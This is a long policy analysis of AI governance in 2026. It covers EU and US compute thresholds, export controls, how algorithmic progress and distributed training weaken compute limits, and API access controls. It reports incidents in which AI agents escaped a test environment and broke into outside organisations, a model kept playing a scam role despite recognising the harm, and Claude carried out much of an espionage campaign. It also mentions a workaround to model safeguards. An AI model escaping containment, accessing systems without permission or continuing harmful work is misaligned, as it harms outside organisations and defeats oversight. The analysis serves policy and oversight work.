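To speed up construction in the United States, President Trump signed a bipartisan law on 3 December 2026 that shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Federal regulators will require new data centres to have plans to pay for any increase in electricity demand or to build their own power supply. These conditions protect other electricity customers and do not cover what the data centre computes. They may make oversight a little harder,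 since a site with its own power plant depends less on a grid company that could report its consumption or disconnect it.

Malaysia plans to collect information that would be more useful for checking on chips. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare the two. If a site reported importing 20,000 H100s but drew only 5 megawatts, most of the chips would have to be idle, uninstalled or somewhere else, and an inspector could visit to count them. The comparison would be much less useful for a site that also ran thousands of ordinary servers, and it would not show who was renting the chips.

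## Which duties attach to the trained model?

A cloud operator can estimate how much arithmetic a training run used without reading the customer's code. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use this amount, called training compute, to decide which models to regulate. Developers whose models exceed a set threshold have duties such as publishing safety plans, testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents.

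### Why the laws count operations

Nobody can test a model before it exists, but developers have to plan their computing budgets before training starts. A legal threshold set in FLOP therefore lets them know months in advance whether a law will apply. It also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At 40% of peak speed and two to three dollars per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours and costs $14 million to $21 million, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs ten times as much.

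The usual estimate uses the six-operation rule of thumb:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, is a useful historical example because Meta published the figures. The model has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

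A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware use. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for this model, with the chips running at 38 to 43% of their peak speed. At 40%, the total is about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16% more than the first estimate, probably because the chip-hours include time lost to faults and restarts. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines allow either method, with an error of up to 30%.

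The formula works best for pre-training. It leaves out the extra computing power that reinforcement learning needs to generate answers. The EU guidelines and California's law both count training after the first run, so a developer near a threshold has to add up the computing power used in several stages.

| Legal line | Training compute | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU: probably a general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | 380 times the line |
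| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 times the line |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10²⁶ FLOP | 38% of the line |
| US control on exporting closed weights (rescinded) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 38% of the line |

Llama 3.1 405B would therefore face the EU's strictest duties and none of the American ones.

### Duties on every general-purpose model in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products. The Commission's guidelines add an indicative threshold because this definition is hard to apply. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above the compute threshold that only transcribes speech would not qualify, because it performs just one task.

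Since 2 August 2025, the provider of a new general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

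The copyright duty builds on an older EU rule that lets companies copy text and images for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the right. A provider's policy must set out how it finds and respects these reservations, which website owners often write in a file that web crawlers can read.

The training-data summary follows a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The provider names the large public datasets it used, describes its licensed and user data, and lists the 10% of web domains from which it copied the most content. Small companies list fewer domains. A newspaper can use the summary to check whether its site was a major source, but not whether a particular article was in the data.

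California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. It has no compute threshold, so it also applies to companies far too small for the state's frontier AI law to cover.

### Added duties for the most capable models

Under the AI Act, a model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. It would have to do so for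 the systemic-risk duties to apply to DeepSeek-V3, which falls well below the threshold.

Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests that try to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them from attack. The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

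The Act gives little detail on how much testing is enough. Independent experts filled in much of this in a Code of Practice that the EU published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance with the law in some other way. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. When the code came out, Meta refused to sign it, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

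Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and what it will do at each. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and the evidence that they are acceptable. It normally has to bring in outside evaluators too. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and as long as 15 days for some other harms.

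The main weakness is that each developer proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a critique that the Act leaves private companies to define the risks they must control. The AI Office can object, but it needs enough technical knowledge to show that a company's risk limit is too high.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

A bank that fine-tunes someone else's model does not normally become a provider under these rules. The Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out how much compute the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

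For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, equivalent to training the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. A bank that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of its own documents would use about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would have to document only its own changes, but the added safety duties would also apply if the modified model were one with systemic risk.

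This keeps thousands of ordinary businesses out of the rules for model providers. But computing power is a particularly poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, since removing a model's safety training takes very little of it. The one-third threshold would exclude that change but include a harmless one, such as very large-scale training in several new languages.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

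The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion even if nobody had proved its model unsafe.

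The AI Office sent its first requests on 29 August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training-data summaries nor joined informal talks about compliance, Mondaq reports. OpenAI said it was publishing its summaries, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026).

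Many companies had published nothing a year after the duty began, which suggests that compliance was poor while nobody could enforce it. Some may have had a lawful excuse, because models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that by mid-October the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

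The Commission has limited capacity to check what companies tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began. The Commission is advised by a panel of 60 scientific experts and is building its own secure test environments (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). Companies that build on a model can help by filing complaints when its provider breaks the rules. They may be the first to notice that the documentation is wrong, though a small firm could be reluctant to report the supplier it depends on.

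### How the American states differ

The United States has no federal law like the EU's, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments in early 2026, largely follows the Californian model.

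| | EU | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line for the main safety duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue line | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Outside checks | Usually expected under the code | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
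| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Both state laws rely mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can penalise a developer for not following its framework, but it does not decide whether the framework is strict enough. The fines are small compared with the cost of a training run.

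Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, goes further by requiring annual outside audits. It also lists development among the activities it regulates, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment, according to a commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Unlike a reader of a published report, an auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it describes. The value of an audit will depend on how much the developer has to show the auditor and on whether an auditor who relies on the developer's fees is willing to criticise it.

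### Models that only their developer uses

Before a model is released, only rules that bind its developer can govern it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that an unreleased model can still harm outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke in after escaping a test environment that was meant to keep them off the internet while the company assessed their hacking skills. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Anthropic also found that models it was testing had broken into three organisations, and that Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

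It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. Huxiu's commentator considers this a structural gap from a time when legislators thought of a model as a finished product.

Under the Act's introduction, a provider's purely internal use of its own model can fall outside the rules, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to them. Ansari also cites legal research finding only narrow exceptions for AI systems a company uses internally. However, an introduction helps courts interpret a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

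A Commission official took a middle position. According to Punto Informatico, the official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge that reading in court. Even if the Commission won, its approach would have a drawback, because safety duties are most useful before a model escapes. The Code of Practice partly makes up for this, since signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

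California deals with internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York's amended act has similar provisions. Huxiu's commentator describes risk assessments of internal use as one of the main ways that state law applies to models before release.

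Incident reporting in California is much narrower. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

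The attack on Hugging Face does not appear to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. Only the last category could plausibly fit, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply broken out of a poorly isolated test environment. A state that wants to receive reports of similar near misses would need a broader definition, such as one that includes any unauthorised access to an outsider's computers.

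### The export control on weights

In January 2025 the United States tried to control exports of AI models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to many countries. It also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the US and certain allied countries could export weights without a licence if they stored them securely abroad, but not to countries under an arms embargo.

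The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone could already download. It also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones, even if training them had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The control would have loosened as open-weight models improved. This was sensible, since there is little point in stopping a company from exporting what its rivals give away. But officials would have had to compare models' capabilities, because they could not tell which of two models was more powerful by counting operations.

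Companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025, the month most of its requirements were due to start. The November 2026 rule formally removed the control on model weights, according to National Law Review. In that rule, the government said the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA. There is therefore no evidence of how well the Diffusion Rule would have worked.

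The government had meanwhile applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and Amazon had reported a way around them. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). Anthropic said the workaround was simple and that similar ones existed for other public models.

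The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to address security risks, work with the government on releasing future models and report malicious activity. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

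### Compute, capability or company?

The June order targeted what a model could do, which is closer to the danger than the number of operations used to train it. But the order also shows why legislators hesitate to base laws on capability. Anthropic had no published line to check its model against, it disagreed with the government about how serious the flaw was, and its customers lost access with almost no warning. Test results also depend on how hard the testers try, and a model may do much better with new tools. Under such a law, a developer would usually learn whether its model was covered only after paying to train it.

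Compute thresholds avoid most of these problems but can miss dangerous models. Ansari describes four ways for a developer to get strong capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model answers. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as training methods improve. The Commission can change the EU's figure without a new act of parliament, while California's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

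A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares universities and small companies from duties written for companies like OpenAI, but it is a worse guide to risk. A laboratory could raise billions of dollars, train a very capable model and use it only for its own research before earning $500 million. California would still count it as a frontier developer, but would not require a safety framework or summaries of internal risks. An earlier version of New York's act avoided this gap by covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, regardless of revenue.

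For models under development, spending is probably the better test of which companies to cover, because it rises before there is a product to test or sell. Capability tests are more useful for deciding what a covered developer must do, such as how tightly to guard the weights. The EU's design comes closest to combining the two kinds of evidence, since the compute threshold covers most of the models that matter and the Commission can add or exempt others after assessing their capabilities. The Commission still needs enough skilled staff to make those judgements, and 36 people is very few for an industry that releases new frontier models every few weeks.

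## How long does control over computing power last?

Chip export rules, cloud checks and training thresholds are based on the assumption that building a dangerous model takes a lot of computing power. Most of them also use fixed numbers, such as 10²⁶ FLOP or 12 million TPP. These numbers mean less as developers learn to train with less arithmetic, get more out of models after pre-training, and spread training across distant machines.

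### Better algorithms and data

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on tests of how well models predict text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall of just under 3× a year, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×.

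A later estimate is higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed this relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in one generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. But using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, using Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

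Both studies mostly describe progress at the frontier. A regulator worried about a dangerous capability also wants to know how soon other developers will catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fitted a trend line for each capability level, using models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by 16× a year on the median line and by 60× in a subjectively weighted average. The forecast for the following year was a 20× fall, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

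Trend lines like these often rest on a few models, and developers may tune newer models for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates of algorithmic progress in pre-training ranging from 1.1× to 300× a year. It gives a personal best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

The time a compute limit lasts follows from the annual rate:

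years = log(reduction in compute) ÷ log(annual factor)

The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The last column shows when a developer could reproduce it with 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a cluster at the November 2026 rental limit can perform in 90 days.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
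|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 3.4 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 16 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 11 months |

Some of this progress may depend on having a large cluster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformer models with the older networks they replaced. The transformer's advantage grew from about 6× at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Very small developers may therefore gain less than the averages suggest. This does little to help regulators, though, because the step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP involves large training runs. The experiments also stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues at the scale of those runs.

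Better data may explain even more of the progress. In one early case of distillation, developers kept 97% of a model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Limits on chips do little to prevent such reductions in compute.

All this weakens fixed training thresholds most. A legislature could lower them, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁴ in a little over four years to keep covering the same capability. At the chip-rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million, so the law would soon reach universities and small start-ups. If the legislature left the threshold unchanged, the law would still cover the biggest developers but miss more and more models that can do what a covered model does today.

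### More capability after pre-training

Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's threshold might miss reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training. The EU's guidelines and California's law now count this later training, but the six-operation formula leaves it out. To check a developer's total, an auditor would also need logs of the answers the model generated during training, including those the developer discarded.

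Caputo's other concern is harder to fix. The Commission can monitor a few companies that do very large training runs. But if developers can reach the same capability with less compute, many more companies could produce a model that deserves scrutiny, and a compute threshold will not help the Commission choose which models to test.

A model can also do better without further training if it uses more computation on each request. It might write a long chain of reasoning, try a problem many times and choose the best answer, or use software tools and check the results. Suppose a model with 65 billion weights answers a question in 500 tokens. At two FLOP per weight per token, this takes 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP. If the model instead makes 100 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, it uses 10,000 times as many FLOP. Its training compute, and therefore its legal classification, stays the same.

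On H100s running at 10% of their peak speed, those 100 attempts would take about two chip-hours and cost around $5, which a determined user could easily afford. A company making 100 attempts at each of a million questions a day would need about 76,000 H100s.

In *Beyond Training*, his September 2026 review of controls on inference, Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model used more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The saving must vary by task and is probably largest in areas such as programming, where software can check each attempt.

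To include this work, a regulator would have to count the tokens a model uses on each task, including reasoning that the user never sees, and add them up for each customer. Large providers already record reasoning tokens for billing. Ansari found that 15 of the 20 mechanisms he reviewed for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference use technology that a major provider already has in production. He rated 13 of the 20 as adequate against a user with few resources, but none as adequate against a state that runs a model on its own machines. These ratings are informed judgements, and a second rater who checked seven mechanisms for readiness agreed exactly on five.

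Token counts would also be a poor measure of danger, because an agent that sorts a company's invoices may use far more tokens than one that finds a serious software flaw. Collecting these counts raises more privacy problems than keeping training records does. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications.

Chip limits work better here, because long computations for many users need a lot of hardware, but the limits have to account for memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate answers for reinforcement learning, so this step takes more chip-hours than updating the weights. Total processing performance (TPP) doesn't measure memory bandwidth. About 5,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips have the same total TPP as 750 H100s but eight times the memory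 bandwidth. A limit set only in TPP therefore allows much more inference and reinforcement learning on some chips than on others.

### Training over distant machines

Large developers could train one model across several of their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Each site would still draw more than 800 megawatts on average, so they would be hard to hide from a government. A training run that pooled small groups of chips over the internet would be much harder to find.

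The main technical obstacle is communication, since the machines normally exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each of about 235,000 updates would take eight days to exchange.

Developers get round this by letting each participant train alone for many steps before sharing corrections. In experiments with one such method, DiLoCo, participants could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. Developers can also send only the largest corrections and store each number in fewer bits. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would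 need six times as much compute as a central cluster.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B* what they call the largest training run of this kind. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join, and a blockchain-based system scored and rewarded contributions. Participants took 30 steps between exchanges and compressed their corrections more than 146-fold. The model has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

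Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (67.1% to 65.6%), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6% to 84.3%). The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of how much the slow connections reduced quality.

Covenant-72B is still far from the frontier. It used about a twentieth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest training runs over the internet, which use around 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown by about 20× a year since 2020, compared with a recent 5× a year for frontier training. If both trends continued from December 2025, internet runs would catch up in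 about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that this will happen by 2030, because the organisers would struggle to get enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That would be too little to train a frontier model but enough to cross the EU's threshold without using a large data centre. A network with as much investment as Bitcoin's could do about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though its members would presumably expect to be paid, as Bitcoin miners are.

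Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because participants can generate answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model while they wait for new weights. The company Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 this way, using more than 800 machines to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. The machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those doing the training.

Cloud checks are the most exposed to distributed training, because an operator that rented out one participant's chips would see only a small customer. A participant with eight B200s has a TPP of about 288,000, or 2.4% of the November rental limit. But the network behind Covenant-72B sustained about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in late 2025, roughly three times as much as a cluster at that limit running at 40% of peak speed.

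Limits on links between chips would do little to stop such a run either. The limit BIS once suggested, one gigabyte per second, is more than 130 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure for a typical home connection. In his paper on hardware, Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade. Epoch AI's figures suggest that a distributed frontier run would require a network with billions of dollars' worth of chips. Smaller runs that matter to regulators could become hard to detect much sooner.

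### What a delay is worth

Defenders of compute controls can reply that the leading developers also use better algorithms, and have more chips to run them on. Suppose algorithms improve by 3× a year while the leaders' training compute grows by 5×. After two years, a company with a fixed cluster could do what once took nine times its compute, but the leaders could do what once took 225 times their original compute. The company would be further behind the leaders, even though it had passed a level that used to be out of its reach.

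Whether the controls last therefore depends on what they are for. An export rule meant to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones can work as long as extra compute produces better models. Ho and colleagues (2024) found that growth in compute contributed more to progress in language models from 2012 to 2023 than better algorithms did. The advantage may be shrinking, since Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved over a year without much growth in training compute.

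A rule meant to keep one dangerous capability scarce stops working much sooner. The table's estimates range from 11 months to 3.4 years for a developer that trains from scratch on a cluster at the rental limit. Someone who can download an open-weight model with that capability does not have to wait that long. A shortage of chips for inference would not offer much protection either, because a few copies of a model can be enough to do great harm.

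The delay is still useful if governments treat it as a warning period. The largest developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first, and a threshold that covers them lets officials learn about it before smaller developers can reproduce it. That gives defenders time to prepare. To do this, a threshold only has to cover the first models with the capability, but the government has to pass on what it learns quickly enough for others to act.

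## What can a developer control when others use its model through an API?

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can refuse a harmful request, even one that would take only seconds to run on a few chips. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this arrangement its name. Users interact with the model through the API, while the developer limits what they can do with it and tries to keep them from copying or altering it.

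### Lending out a tool

Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. A developer that publishes the file can't limit people to harmless uses. Microsoft researchers tried to restrict the use of DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

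An API lets a customer, such as a bank, use a model without receiving its weights. Every request arrives through an account, so the developer can log it, charge for it, filter it or refuse it. The developer can also tighten its rules later or withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous.

Shevlane distinguishes controls on use, which limit who may use a model and for what, from controls that stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building a copy. Controls on use can be built into the model or applied outside it. A developer that didn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who planned to offer diagnoses. Vetting customers leaves the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else, but customers can lie about their plans.

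### From sign-up to suspension

The first control is an identity check, which is often light. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company's systems can demand proof of identity when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and that it bans accounts that fail to provide it. Waiting for such signs keeps sign-up easy for ordinary customers, but it also lets a fraudster with a stolen payment card use the model before having to prove their identity. Attackers can avoid sign-up altogether by stealing an API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. One group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

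Providers also exclude some countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic prohibits use of its services in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned by firms from unsupported countries. Customers can disguise their location by sending requests through a computer in another country, and their ownership by setting up a shell company.

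A usage policy states what approved customers may do. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 treated some uses, such as extracting keywords, as generally safe and banned others, such as spam. OpenAI would judge a third group, such as writing social media posts, case by case. According to Shevlane, OpenAI would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only maths questions but wanted to keep customers from building an open-ended one. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

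To enforce the policy, providers run classifiers, models that read requests and answers and flag or block prohibited ones. When abuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than abusive ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is abusive, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would block 95 abusive ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. More than nine in ten blocked requests would be harmless, so a provider that banned customers after a single flag would mostly ban people who had not broken the policy.

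Providers also look for patterns across an account, or across many accounts that seem to belong together. Anthropic's September report describes a network of fake dating apps in which Claude played about three of every four people a user saw. Claude sent roughly 2.4 million messages in two weeks, and users paid to keep chatting. The apps' instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary companion service, so no single exchange revealed the scheme. In a few exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. The accounts were a clearer sign of the operation, because most belonged to known reseller networks.

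Finally, the provider can impose a quota, suspend an account or ban every account linked to an operation. It can also make repeated attempts expensive by charging for requests that its safeguards block. Anthropic has done this for some blocked requests since 24 September 2026, even when the customer gets no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

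### What providers have caught

GPS Daily's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic said a small number of the break-ins succeeded.

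As with Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing emails, Claude lacked the context to judge the request, because real security firms do ask for this kind of work and it could not check whether the customer had the target's permission. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals, now used similar methods.

Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to build offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise AI systems to work together, not in technical skill.

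OpenAI publishes similar reports, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. In a later case, ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on other covert operations, so OpenAI's logs contained evidence of a much larger effort and were probably more useful than the refusal.

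These reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how common misuse is or how much of it providers catch. Anthropic says its published cases "aren't typical misuse", because it chooses the most notable and novel ones. Counting a provider's bans doesn't show how well it is doing either, since a rise could come from more abuse or better detection. Attackers who split their work among several providers are especially easy to miss. The operators of the dating apps used other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so each provider saw only part of the scheme.

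An outside auditor could better estimate what share of abuse a provider detects by opening test accounts without telling the provider's investigators, using them to imitate known kinds of abuse, and recording how many the investigators found. This would still miss methods the auditor had not thought of, but it would give the public a detection rate that did not depend on the provider's own reports of its successes.

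### Who gets the most capable versions?

Providers can also give customers different levels of access. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of them makers or maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It later split the model line in two. Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 are available to the public and have stronger safeguards, while Mythos 5 and 5.1 are available only to approved users.

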